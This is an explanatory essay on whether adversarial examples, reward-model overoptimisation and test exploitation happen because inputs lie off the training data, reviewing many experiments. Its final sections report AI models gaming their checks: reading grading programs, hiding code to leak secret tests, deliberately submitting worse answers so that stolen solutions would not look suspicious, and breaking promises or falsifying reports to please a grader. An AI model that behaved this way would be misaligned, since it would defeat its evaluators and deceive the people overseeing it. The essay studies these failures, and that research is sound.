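Any image of 150,528 numbers is unusual in some way. When a network fails on one, people can easily find something unusual about the image and call it the cause, but they rarely look for anything unusual when the network succeeds. The many meanings of "unlike the training data" make this easier. If a failed input is close to the training data, someone can say that it has low density. If its density is high, they can say that it lies outside the hull or in a direction in which the data do not vary. Used this way, the explanation fits every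 possible observation, so it predicts nothing.

The best reply is a case in which researchers knew the manifold before they looked for failures. Kindermans and Staats generated images of curves from a formula, so they knew which images belonged to the data, and trained a network to recognise whether a curve crosses itself. The network was right on 98.75% of new images. When an attacker could make small changes to any pixel, accuracy fell to about 13%. When the attacker could change only the numbers in the formula, which kept every result a proper image of a curve, even the most effective attack left accuracy at about 95%.

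Damage also grew with the size of the pixel changes, but it did not grow steadily with the size of the changes to the formula. The attacker could still vary 1,200 numbers in the formula, compared with 3,600 pixels, so having too few numbers to vary probably does not explain the difference.

Another experiment had the opposite result. The essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes a network that learned to tell apart points on two concentric spheres, with radii of 1 and 1.3, in a high-dimensional space. It made no errors on 10 million random test points, but the shape of its decision boundary implied that it would mislabel some points exactly on one of the spheres, so a search could find those errors without leaving the manifold. The essay also discusses a rival explanation of adversarial images, in which networks rely on real but fragile patterns that people do not notice.

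No known formula describes the manifold of natural images or texts, so researchers need a substitute, and some plausible substitutes are inadequate. Schulte and Rügamer prove that in most kinds of network, the true dimension of the data cannot increase from one layer to the next. But the usual estimates of dimension rise through the early layers, so they must be measuring something else, perhaps how evenly the data spread over different directions.

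The common-cause view makes predictions that could turn out false if its defenders accept three tests:

1. Someone fixes a measure of unfamiliarity beforehand, without using the network's errors. It might be the distance to the nearest training examples, or the density under a separate model.
2. Failures become more frequent or more severe as this measure rises, when the searches are equally thorough.
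3. Failures vanish, or nearly so, when the search has to stay near the data but is otherwise just as thorough.

The straight line fitted to a curve passes all three tests. Distance from the interval between 0 and 1 is an obvious measure of how far a point is from the data, the error grows with that distance, and restricting the search to the interval removes nearly all of the error.

The example with normal errors shows why the second test alone is too weak. As N rises from 10 to 1,000, the KL divergence of best-of-N from ordinary sampling, ln N − (N − 1)/N, rises from 1.4 to 5.9 nats, and the winner's average error rises from 1.1 to 2.3. Failures therefore seem to grow with distance from the data, but N also measures how hard the developer searched. Every candidate is already an ordinary response from the language model, so restricting the search to such responses leaves the error unchanged,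 and the example fails the third test.

The same three tests apply to adversarial images, exploited reward models, excessive steering and exploited world models. Because steering often involves no search, its second and third tests should compare added vectors of equal size, some that keep the activations close to their natural range and some that do not.

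## Do adversarial examples lie off the data manifold?

An attacker who wants to fool an image classifier unnoticed has to keep the change small, so researchers set a limit on it. Suppose a network gives an image x its correct label. An adversarial example is an image x + δ that the network labels differently, although the correct label is still the same, with

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

This means no entry of δ is larger than ε in either direction. A common test uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each photograph is a list of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1, and the usual limit is ε = 8/255. Other experiments limit the Euclidean length of δ instead.

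A network's robust accuracy is the share of test images that it labels correctly and that have no adversarial example within the limit. Nobody can check every possible δ, so researchers run several strong attacks and count the images on which all of them fail. This count may be too high, since an untried attack might succeed, but it can't be too low.

The common-cause view requires that the network fail on adversarial images because they have left the data manifold. Showing that these images lie off the manifold is only weak evidence for this, since random noise also takes a photograph off the manifold, usually without fooling the network.

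### Weights that training never changes

A linear classifier is the simplest case in which leaving the manifold can cause a failure. It multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results,

f(x) = w · x

and answers "cat" if the score is positive and "dog" if it is negative. At each step, gradient descent changes w by a weighted sum of training inputs. If those inputs all lie in a subspace (a flat region through the origin, like a plane in three-dimensional space), then so do all the changes to w. The part of w at right angles to the subspace, w⊥, keeps its random initial value, like the weight on the unused coordinate z in the earlier example. A change δ in such a direction moves the score by w⊥ · δ, an amount on which the training data have no influence.

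In high dimensions, small changes off the data manifold can have a large combined effect on a classifier's score. Suppose each image has 150,528 values, but only 100 of them vary in the training data and the rest are always mid-grey, coded as 0. A standard method draws the initial weights from a normal distribution with variance 1/150,528, so their average size is about 0.002. An attacker moves each of the 150,428 constant values by 5/255, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative. Together, these changes raise the score by about 6. Suppose the original image scored −5, which means the classifier gave "dog" a probability above 99%. The altered image scores about 1, so the classifier labels it a cat.

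If the attacker instead chooses up or down at random for each value, the score typically moves by only 0.02, even though the image leaves the subspace by the same distance. Szegedy and colleagues likewise found that random noise did far less harm than adversarial changes. If this mechanism is right, an attack on one network should also mostly fail on another that started from different random weights, because the second network has a different w⊥.

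Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, proved a similar result for networks with one hidden layer of m units. They assume that ℓ of the d input dimensions are at right angles to the data, and that ℓ is many times m. With high probability, some change at right angles to the data, no longer than

8√2 · |N(x)| · (m/k) · √(d/ℓ)

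then reverses the answer. Here N(x) is the network's output, and k is the number of hidden units that are active on x and count towards the other answer. The fewer dimensions the data occupy, the smaller the last factor is. A single direction works for all inputs that have the same answer.

The harmful weights are left over from initialisation, so starting with smaller weights can reduce them, as can a penalty that shrinks all weights during training. Melamed and colleagues tried smaller initial weights on handwritten digits projected onto a 32-dimensional subspace. Attacks at right angles to the subspace then needed larger changes, while attacks within it needed about the same as before. So in this case the two kinds of attack exploit different weaknesses.

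Real data usually vary a little in every direction, so few weights stay completely unchanged. *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability* (Haldar, Xing and colleagues, 2024) extends the argument to directions in which the data vary only slightly. Gradient descent has to take steps small enough for the directions with the most variation, which makes it slow in the others. In a linear model, a direction with a hundredth of the variance needs roughly a hundred times as many steps.

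The delay matters when the classes overlap in the directions with the most variation. In their example, wing length separates most birds from most insects, but a hummingbird has shorter wings than some insects. The classifier also needs to use the presence of a beak, which varies less, and it learns this slowly. Until it does, its decision boundary, the surface where its answer changes, runs too close to many of the animals. This may be why compressing images to their main directions of variation has not made networks robust in practice, even though it removes the unused directions.

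*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, 2021) proposes a more general account for deep networks. Early in training, the decision boundary moves close to the whole image manifold. Later, training bends it into shallow dimples, so that it passes just below each cat image and just above each dog image. The boundary is then a short distance from every photograph, in a direction in which photographs do not vary. This would explain why adversarial changes are so small and why they look like noise rather than parts of a dog. Shamir and colleagues plotted these two phases for toy data in two and three dimensions.

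### Attacks on known manifolds

Most experiments that compare attacks on and off the manifold date from 2018 to 2022. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, generated images of the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts, so they knew the manifold exactly. They changed pixels to fool a classifier, then looked for the image on the manifold nearest to each altered image. This was almost always the original, so the attack had left the manifold at nearly a right angle.

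The nearly right angle between adversarial changes and the manifold is less informative than it sounds. Each image has 784 pixels, but only six numbers describe how a letter in a given font can vary (its position, slant, size and rotation). A random direction typically has only about 9% of its length along the manifold, so almost any change that ignores the manifold will leave it at nearly a right angle.

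Their other main result is stronger evidence. They trained classifiers on between 250 and 40,000 images and attacked each in two ways. One attack could change only the six numbers, which kept every image on the manifold. It succeeded less often as the training data grew, and the ordinary test error fell with it. The pixel attack succeeded about equally often however much data they used. Stutz and colleagues conclude that on-manifold adversarial examples are generalisation errors. More data from the manifold reduces these errors but does little to reduce errors in the region around it, as the common-cause view would predict.

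Kindermans and Staats tested the effect of missing data more directly with their images of curves, on which a pixel attack had cut accuracy to about 13%. They trained another network on the same kind of images with random noise added to every pixel, so the training data also covered the area around the manifold. Under the same attack, this network's accuracy was 92.84%, and its remaining errors were mostly on curves that people also find hard. Adding data from off the manifold therefore removed most of the failure, as we would expect if missing data caused it.

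Kindermans and Staats note that noise training had helped much less on the photographs in CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Even for curves, accuracy fell to 88.52% when they doubled the width and height of the images and the length of the attack. The volume around a manifold grows exponentially with the size of the attack, so covering it with examples soon takes too much data.

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (2018), Gilmer, Metz and colleagues obtained the opposite result with the two concentric spheres described earlier. They trained a network on 50 million points in 500 dimensions, and it made no errors on 20 million new ones. They then searched for errors while keeping each point on its sphere. On the inner sphere, which has a radius of 1, the nearest error was on average 0.18 away from a random point, while the closest two of 10,000 random points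 were 1.25 apart.

They also proved that this is almost unavoidable. If a classifier is correct on a share p of the inner sphere in n dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(p) / √n

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. For an error rate of one in 10 million and n = 500, this gives about 0.23. The bound holds for any classifier, however its errors are arranged, because most of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to any region that covers even a small share of it.

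Adversarial examples can therefore exist on a manifold for a reason unrelated to missing data. But a sphere in 500 dimensions is 499-dimensional, so points can leave it in only one direction. Gilmer and colleagues found no errors when they searched on spheres in fewer than 100 dimensions. If photographs vary in only a few dozen directions, this effect is probably small for them, but it could be large if the usual estimates of that number are much too low, as they may be.

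### Approximate manifolds for photographs

The manifold of photographs is unknown, so an on-manifold attack must use a substitute for it. *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Yang and colleagues, 2022) uses two, one of which is a generative model that turns a short list of numbers into an image. The attacker changes those numbers instead of the pixels, so every result is an image that the model can produce.

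They tried this on ordinary networks and on networks that had undergone adversarial training, in which developers attack the training images and teach the network the correct labels for the results. The table gives the accuracy that remained:

| Dataset | Training | No attack | Pixel attack | Generative-model attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Standard | 98.8% | 3.9% | 10.7% |
| MNIST | Adversarial | 98.7% | 95.5% | 15.5% |
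| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 91.8% | 5.4% | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 80.7% | 50.2% | 8.5% |
| ImageNet | Standard | 74.7% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| ImageNet | Adversarial | 73.3% | 38.9% | 7.2% |

Xiao and colleagues conclude that on-manifold attacks succeed more often than off-manifold ones. The gap is large for adversarially trained networks, but for standard ones it is small and appears only on CIFAR-10. The comparison also isn't quite fair, because the limit on the generative attack applies to the generative model's internal representation, so the image itself may change much more than a pixel attack would allow. The generated images also may not be natural. When Stutz and colleagues ran their on-manifold attack on photographs of faces, most of the resulting images were not very realistic.

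The second substitute avoids the problem of size. Xiao and colleagues found the directions in which the training images of a class vary most and least, then attacked along each set while limiting the length of the change to the image. On CIFAR-10, an attack that used only the 500 directions of most variation reduced a standard network's accuracy to 12%. Accuracy fell to 22% with the 500 directions of least variation and to about 5% with all 3,072 directions.

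This counts against the idea that attacks work mainly through directions in which the data barely vary, but it doesn't show that the altered images are natural. The 500 directions span a flat region where most images look nothing like photographs. According to Melamed and colleagues, 216 directions already account for 95% of the variation in CIFAR-10.

The third test set out earlier was whether failures disappear when an equally thorough search has to stay near the data. They become much rarer for fonts and curves but not for photographs, where the substitutes for the true data manifold are too loose to tell whether the search stayed near the data.

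### Patterns that people do not notice

A different kind of experiment needs no estimate of the manifold at all. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, call any function f that assigns a number to an image a feature. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

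where E is the average over real images. It is robust if it remains useful after an attacker has made the worst allowed change to each image:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A useful feature that fails this second condition is non-robust. It might be a faint texture that is slightly more common in photographs of dogs and that an attacker can add to any photograph. Ordinary training rewards a network for using it, since the loss depends only on how well a feature predicts the label.

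To show that such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues slightly altered each image in a training set so that a standard network misclassified it, then replaced the correct label with the network's wrong one. To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled, with obvious cats labelled "dog". A new network trained from scratch on this set classified ordinary, unaltered test images well, so the small changes must have contained information that helps a network recognise real dogs.

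Shamir and colleagues give a geometric explanation of the same result. The attack moves cats to just below the manifold and dogs to just above it. When the new network bends its boundary around these displaced images, the boundary ends up close to the first network's. But their explanation does not require the boundary to bend. A flat boundary along the manifold would separate the displaced images just as well, though it could not classify unaltered images, which lie on it.

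Adversarial images may well lie in regions without data, even though non-robust features exist. A cat with a dog's faint texture, for example, combines two patterns that both occur in real photographs, but rarely or never together. However, the experiment contradicts the claim that a network's output in such regions is arbitrary. The network classifies the image as a dog because it has correctly learned that this texture goes with dogs, and more photographs of the same kind would only confirm that.

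Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that adversarial examples may have other causes. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, tried to separate the causes by training four more networks, identical to the attacked one except for their random starting weights. If an adversarial image also changes the predictions of these four, it probably uses a feature of the data. If it changes only the attacked network's prediction, they call it a bug.

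Weak attacks produced a sizeable share of bugs, while stronger ones mostly used features. Bugs were also fragile. Crawford and colleagues built images to fool only one network, then applied small random shifts, rotations and colour changes. The network returned to the correct label about 86% of the time, whereas ordinary adversarial images kept their false label about 95% of the time.

The subspace mechanism predicts bugs, since leftover random weights differ from one network to the next. The mechanism therefore probably explains some weak attacks, but not most strong ones. However, Crawford and colleagues expect a continuous range between the two kinds, and networks of the same design might share a weakness that doesn't come from the data.

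They also repeated another experiment by Ilyas and colleagues, who had tried to remove non-robust features from a training set so that ordinary training on it would produce a robust network. In the repetition, the network had a robust accuracy of only 2.0% at ε = 8/255, compared with 61.6% after adversarial training. Crawford and colleagues found that the cleaned training set still contained non-robust features.

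Some researchers think adversarial examples may result from superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. An attack can then change many unrelated features slightly, and because of the overlap, these changes add up to a large change in the feature that matters. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) suggests that this may be the primary explanation. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) claims only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not that it is necessary. According to *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026), adversarial training makes a network abandon non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to fit into the same space. On this account, an attack may well leave the manifold, but it works because the features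 overlap, not because the input is far from the data.

### How much of image space a network recognises

Salvatore and colleagues examine the whole set of images that a network confidently puts in a class. They call this set the network's perceptual manifold for the class c:

PM = {x : p(c | x) > 0.9}

Here p(c | x) is the probability the network gives to class c for image x. To sample from the set, they started with an image of random noise and repeatedly changed its pixels in the direction that most increased the probability of the class, keeping every value between 0 and 1, until the probability exceeded 0.9. They collected up to a million samples this way.

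They then measure how many directions the samples vary in. If λⱼ is the variance of the samples along the j-th of their principal directions, the participation ratio is

d = (Σ λⱼ)² / Σ λⱼ²

When the variance is equal in k directions and zero in the rest, this formula gives k. When the variance is unequal across those k directions, the result is less than k. For example, variances of 9 and 1 give 100/82, or about 1.2 dimensions.

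For a standard CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% accuracy and 0% robust accuracy, the participation ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. For real photographs of a single class, it was about 10, and a second measure, based on distances between neighbouring images, gave about 20. On ImageNet, a standard network's samples had more than 130,000 dimensions out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for photographs.

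CLIP, a network that scores how well an image matches a caption, gave similar results. The set of images it matched to a caption of random letters had as many dimensions as the set it matched to "a photo of a bedroom". For CLIP, Salvatore and colleagues required a match score of 0.6, about twice what real photographs usually reach, so the set they measured contains few if any real photographs.

They use a simplified model to explain why a higher dimension makes a network easier to attack. Suppose the perceptual manifold is an ellipsoid with d dimensions, placed at random in a space of D dimensions. The expected squared distance from a random image to it is about

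(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. Each dimension that the ellipsoid lacks adds 1/6, the average squared difference between two random numbers from 0 to 1. With D = 3,072, the first term is about 509 for d = 20 but only 2 for d = 3,060. The second term is the distance that remains if the ellipsoid is too small to reach the image.

For ellipsoids about as large as a standard network's perceptual manifold, the reported squared distance falls from about 500 to about 50. An attack with ε = 8/255 can move an image a squared distance of at most 3,072 × (8/255)², or about 3. The model therefore explains why a higher dimension brings the set closer, but not why the set is close enough for such an attack to reach.

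Salvatore and colleagues filled part of this gap with measurements on 18 real CIFAR-10 networks of varying robustness. The participation ratio fell as robust accuracy rose, although nobody had trained the networks to reduce it. The squared distance from a noise image to the perceptual manifold was about 600 for the networks whose manifolds had the fewest dimensions and approached zero for those with the most. In a network with 71% robust accuracy, a few classes had participation ratios of only 80 to 140, and samples from them looked like horses, dogs and deer. A network with 60% also produced a recognisable dog and horse, but the samples from one with 43% were all unrecognisable. Even the most robust networks averaged about 250 dimensions, far more than real photographs have.

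The figure of 3,060 is a participation ratio, which measures how evenly the samples spread, not the dimension of the set they come from. A network's output changes continuously, so any image with a probability above 0.9 has neighbours in every direction that are also above 0.9. The set of such images therefore has the full 3,072 dimensions for every network, robust or not. The samples all start as noise, and a million images of pure noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,063. The standard network's ratio is almost the same, so the search hardly had to change the noise to raise the probability above 0.9.

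The participation ratio and the distance from noise are not independent measurements, because samples from a short search still resemble noise and so have a high participation ratio. But the underlying result doesn't depend on starting from noise. When Salvatore and colleagues started from photographs of other classes instead, the distances were slightly shorter and strongly correlated with the distances from noise.

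This work shifts the question from whether adversarial examples are off the manifold to how networks classify points that are. Two networks trained on the same photographs have the same data manifold, so any altered image is equally far from it for both. Yet one network can have a robust accuracy of 0% and another 71%. Distance from the data alone can't explain that difference. The networks differ in how much of the space away from the data they confidently assign to some class. People can also recognise a cat in a photograph with faint noise, even though the noisy image lies off the manifold.

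On this view, the network is vulnerable because it gives confident answers across a vast range of unnatural images, and an attack only has to find the nearest one. So far, the evidence that a smaller perceptual manifold makes a network robust is only correlational. All the robust networks were trained against attacks in some way, and that training could have reduced the participation ratio and improved robustness separately. A direct test would be to train a network to have a smaller perceptual manifold without showing it any adversarial images, and then attack it.

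## Are reward models exploited because responses are unfamiliar to them?

Developers usually train a reward model on choices between two responses to the same prompt. They fit the reward model r to these choices with the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns two scores into a probability:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(y₂) − r(y₁)))

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%.

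Developers then use the scores for best-of-N or for reinforcement learning, in which the language model writes responses and an algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. After many repetitions, the language model writes responses that it rarely or never wrote when the developers collected their comparisons, but the reward model has stayed the same. On the common-cause view, this is why bad responses get high scores.

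*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) gives an early example from Atari games. The researchers froze a fully trained reward model and trained a new agent from scratch to maximise its output. The predicted score rose while the agent's actual game score fell sharply.

### The rise and fall of the gold score

To find out when higher scores stop meaning better responses, researchers need to know the true quality of many responses, and human judgements are expensive. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* used its 6-billion-parameter gold reward model in place of people. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always choosing the one it scored higher. The researchers trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on 90,000 of these pairs and then optimised a language model against each proxy.

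The proxy score kept rising even after the gold score had begun to fall. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised language model and the original one. Two formulas described the change R in the gold score:

- Best-of-N: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

α sets the early gain and β sets the loss that eventually overtakes it, and both can depend on the proxy. With best-of-N, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. With reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting value at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak. The researchers chose the best-of-N formula using results for N up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results for N up to 60,000.

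Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the gold score fell more slowly. Training proxies on more comparisons also helped, although those trained on fewer than about 2,000 hardly did better than chance. A language model five times as large reached its peak gold score at almost the same KL divergence.

The paper attributes β mostly to responses outside the proxy's training distribution. The curves alone can't establish this, because the earlier example with three possible responses produced the same rise and fall without any unfamiliar response. The paper's comparison of reinforcement learning with best-of-N also complicates the explanation. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence both to reach the peak and to decline from it, but plots of the gold score against the proxy score looked much more alike for the two methods.

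So the damage depended more on how much a method had raised the proxy score than on how far it had moved the language model, at least as measured by KL divergence. This result may be due to the measure, since KL divergence also increases when a language model changes its wording in ways that affect neither score.

Later work has found the same pattern. In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) trained a language model against a 1.1-billion-parameter reward model. The smaller model's score generally rose, while the score from a larger reward model rose early and then collapsed.

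The 2022 formulas did not say clearly how the peak depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit for this. They assume that the quality of responses is normally distributed with standard deviation σ and that each response's quality is independent of the others'. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the average gain in quality is at most

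σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where p is the probability that a given response is a possible answer to the prompt. The term K appears because a small change to the language model can only favour good responses a little, even if the developer knows exactly which they are. The other term appears because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses. Nobody knows anything about the rest, so the best a developer can do is to pick the best of those 2M. Once K exceeds log(1 + 2pM), further optimisation brings no benefit.

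To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies on M comparisons, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000. They recorded the highest gold score that best-of-N reached with each proxy. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this score, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in M. A curve in log M explained 99.0%, so the score's slow growth is more certain than the exact formula. Over this range, √(log M) increases by only about 40%.

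In this theory, an unfamiliar response is expected to be of average quality, so choosing one brings no expected gain or loss. The limit therefore explains why the gold score stops rising, but not why it falls. For the gold score to fall, the reward model has to give high scores to responses that are worse than average.

### Evidence that unfamiliar responses cause errors

If a reward model's output on responses far from its training data depends partly on chance, then reward models that do equally well on ordinary responses should disagree about optimised ones. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested this by training five copies of a language model from scratch with different random seeds, then turning each into five reward models, again with different seeds. They did this for three tasks and three model sizes. The 25 reward models in each group were almost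 equally accurate on held-out comparisons. For summaries of Reddit posts, for example, the largest models averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

They then used one reward model to pick the best of N responses and scored the winner with the others. The others gave it lower scores, especially those built on a different copy of the language model. This gap alone is weak evidence of unfamiliarity, because a regressional effect would also produce it whenever the other reward models don't share all of the first one's errors.

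The results for reinforcement learning are more informative. Eisenstein and colleagues drew five responses to each prompt at intervals during training and compared how different reward models ranked them. The rankings agreed less as training went on, particularly when the penalty for moving away from the original model was weak. The common-cause view predicts this, but part of the fall in agreement may occur because training makes the five responses more similar in quality, and so harder to rank even for reward models that are as accurate as before.

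Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, measured unfamiliarity inside the reward model. They trained a reward model to compress each response into a vector h that keeps only the information needed to predict human preferences. They then measured how far each vector lay from those of responses written before reinforcement learning:

D² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

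Here μ is the average of the earlier vectors and Σ describes how much they vary in each direction. This measure, called the Mahalanobis distance, gives more weight to differences in directions where ordinary responses hardly vary. Across four language models and 15 datasets, responses that exploited the reward model were clear outliers, while normal responses from the same trained models stayed close to the earlier ones.

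The comparison within one trained model shows that training did not move all responses equally. But the distance is not independent of the score. The vector contains little except what the reward model uses to compute the score, so a response with an extreme score will tend to have an unusual vector even if its text is ordinary.

The most obviously unfamiliar exploits are in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*. The researchers trained one language model to attack a reward model, but replaced each token it wrote with a different one according to a fixed rule. The reward model therefore received gibberish, and reinforcement learning could search through gibberish for high scores. They attacked the reward model that ranked first on a public benchmark and compared the results with answers written by GPT-5:

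| Text | Average score | Share scoring above the GPT-5 answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 answers | 17.5 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.4 | 0% |
| Optimised gibberish, first replacement rule | 33.6 | 97.6% |
| Optimised gibberish, second replacement rule | 43.8 | 100% |

Random tokens are at least as unfamiliar as optimised gibberish, yet the reward model correctly gave them low scores. As with image classifiers given random noise, being far from the data was not enough to cause a failure without a search. The experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training would find high-scoring gibberish. A language model normally writes sensible sentences at the start of training, and the attack left out the usual penalty for moving away from the original model.

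A more direct test is to make the new responses familiar and see whether the problem goes away. Developers can do this by collecting comparisons of the optimised model's responses, retraining the reward model and then optimising again. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* worked out what its formula implies for this procedure. If developers divide the distance d into k equal rounds and retrain after each, the final gold score becomes

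R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

provided α and β stay the same from round to round. Retraining thus offsets the loss that the paper attributes to unfamiliar responses, but does nothing about ordinary noise in the scores.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of iterated RLHF with a small language model and a gold reward model that supplied the labels. Overoptimisation generally decreased from round to round and the gold score rose, although the gains became small after three rounds. A little overoptimisation remained after the fourth round in every variant of the procedure they used.

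This is some of the best evidence that unfamiliarity matters, because it comes from changing the training data and not just from observing a correlation. However, the variant that worked best kept the comparisons from all previous rounds, so some of the improvement may come from having more data rather than newer data. The remaining overoptimisation could be noise, or could arise because each round of training shifts the responses away from the reward model's training data again.

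### Faults in the human judgements

Unlike the labels in the gold-model experiments, which are correct by definition, human labels can be wrong. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists several biases in how people compare responses. Some people are swayed too much by the opening words, and many favour responses that agree with them even when those responses are less truthful. The book notes that developers often don't think of these biases when they write instructions for annotators. Preferences for length and formatting arise in a similar way but are easier to detect and correct.

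A reward model that learns these habits is predicting its training data accurately. In tests on Bharadwaj and colleagues' rewritten answers, reward models chose the version with more list formatting in 89.5% of cases. They disagreed with the majority of human judges in only about 15% of these cases, the lowest rate for any feature tested. They also chose the flattering version about as often as people did, though not always in the same cases. Training a language model on reward models' scores will produce more lists and flattery because people chose them. Whether this is an exploit depends on whether people would still approve of their choices after thinking about them, and for flattery they often wouldn't.

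Reward models can also favor features that people don't. Across the five features that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested, adding more of a feature had an average correlation of −0.12 with human preference and +0.36 with the preference of a strong reward model. They then trained the reward models on additional pairs in which the response with more of the feature always lost, which reduced the rate of disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%.

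The rewritten answers may be unfamiliar after all if they contain unusually large amounts of jargon or flattery. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo et al., 2026) offers a better-controlled test. Two attorneys wrote or revised good answers to questions about law, policy and compliance. A language model then rewrote each answer to include one specific fault, such as invented authority or missing caveats, while keeping the length and structure the same. The faulty answers were on average only 1% longer than the good ones.

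They tested eight reward models on these pairs and on a set of more general ones. Overall, the reward models scored the good answer higher in 68 to 84% of pairs, but some did much worse on particular faults. One with 3 billion parameters scored the good answer higher in only 21% of pairs where the faulty answer lacked necessary caveats. Guessing would give 50%, so this reward model consistently favoured overconfident answers rather than scoring arbitrarily.

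The same reward model was right on every pair in a legal category that tested faulty reasoning, and on 99% of pairs in one that tested excessive agreement with the user. Legal answers may be rare in the data that trained these reward models, but that would not explain why the model did so much worse on other legal pairs. Liu and colleagues also corrected much of the error without retraining. A reward model's score is a weighted sum of the numbers in its last internal vector. Removing the part of the weights that responded to a few types of fault raised accuracy on those types by an average of 21 percentage points. The reward models therefore carried information about these faults but gave it the wrong weight.

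### Checkers with no training data

When a language model writes a program, developers often don't need a reward model, because they can test the program on several inputs and compare its outputs with the correct ones. Suppose the task is to sort a list, and the tests use three lists. A program that recognises these three lists and prints stored answers passes every test but cannot sort any other list.

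The checker correctly reports that the program gave the right output for three lists. Nobody fitted the checker to data, so it has no training distribution for the program to leave. The problem is that a program can pass the tests without being able to sort lists in general.

Language models exploit such checkers in practice. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, review several cases:

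- In 2025, Baker and colleagues reported that leading reasoning models, trained by reinforcement learning on coding tasks, stated in their written reasoning that they intended to cheat.
- In 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. The model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In METR's standard set-up for agents, it had the highest detected rate of cheating of any public model so far.
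- Versions of OpenAI's o3 from partway through training looked for the grading program and read it, in up to a third of attempts at some tasks.
- Anthropic's 2026 report on Claude Mythos describes a model that gained unauthorised access to the correct answers. It then submitted a deliberately worse solution, because a perfect score might look suspicious.

In the last case, the model made its submission look more ordinary to avoid detection. A method that flags unusual submissions would have been less likely to catch it.

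Defenders of the common-cause view can reply that the tests are reliable for programs that people normally write. Few programmers trying to sort a list would store three answers, so passing the tests is good evidence that an honest attempt works. Optimisation then leads to programs that people would not normally write. In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, this is an extremal effect, and one collection of exploits mentioned earlier classes hollow implementations as extremal too.

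The reply has some merit, but it changes the claim. The common-cause view was originally about learned functions, which are accurate near their data because they were trained on it. Here, the "data" are only the programs that the author of the tests had in mind. More examples of honest programs would not change the checker's result for the dishonest one. To prevent this kind of cheating, the author has to add tests, choose the inputs at random or keep the model from reading them.

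### Models that aim at the grader

Reinforcement learning reinforces whatever scored well, so an optimiser can exploit a reward model without any knowledge of it. But a capable language model may learn that a grader exists and work out what it rewards. Højmark and colleagues call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its beliefs about its grader guide its behaviour.

This is hard to detect because, whenever the grader rewards helpful behavior, a model that aims to please the grader acts the same as one that aims to help users. The researchers therefore changed the model's beliefs. They generated thousands of fictional articles, memos and other documents in which OpenAI's grader rewards one habit and another party, such as OpenAI's leadership, wants the opposite. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and another on documents with the two preferences swapped. If the copies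 behave differently on the same task, the difference shows which party the model follows.

They applied this method to four checkpoints, or saved versions, of o3 from a single reinforcement-learning run without safety training. They first used harmless habits, such as writing code with single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints favored the grader more strongly than earlier ones. Their choices changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader, such as those between users and leadership. The trend toward the grader was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two.

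They then tested honesty. A model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, but could complete the task only by using it. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

| Checkpoint | Told that the grader wants the task completed and leadership wants honesty | Told the reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Documents about honesty may affect behavior regardless of what they say about the grader. For the early checkpoint, both versions reduced promise-breaking below its original level. The difference between the two columns is therefore more informative than either column alone, and it grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. A second task, in which the model could falsify a report, gave a similar result.

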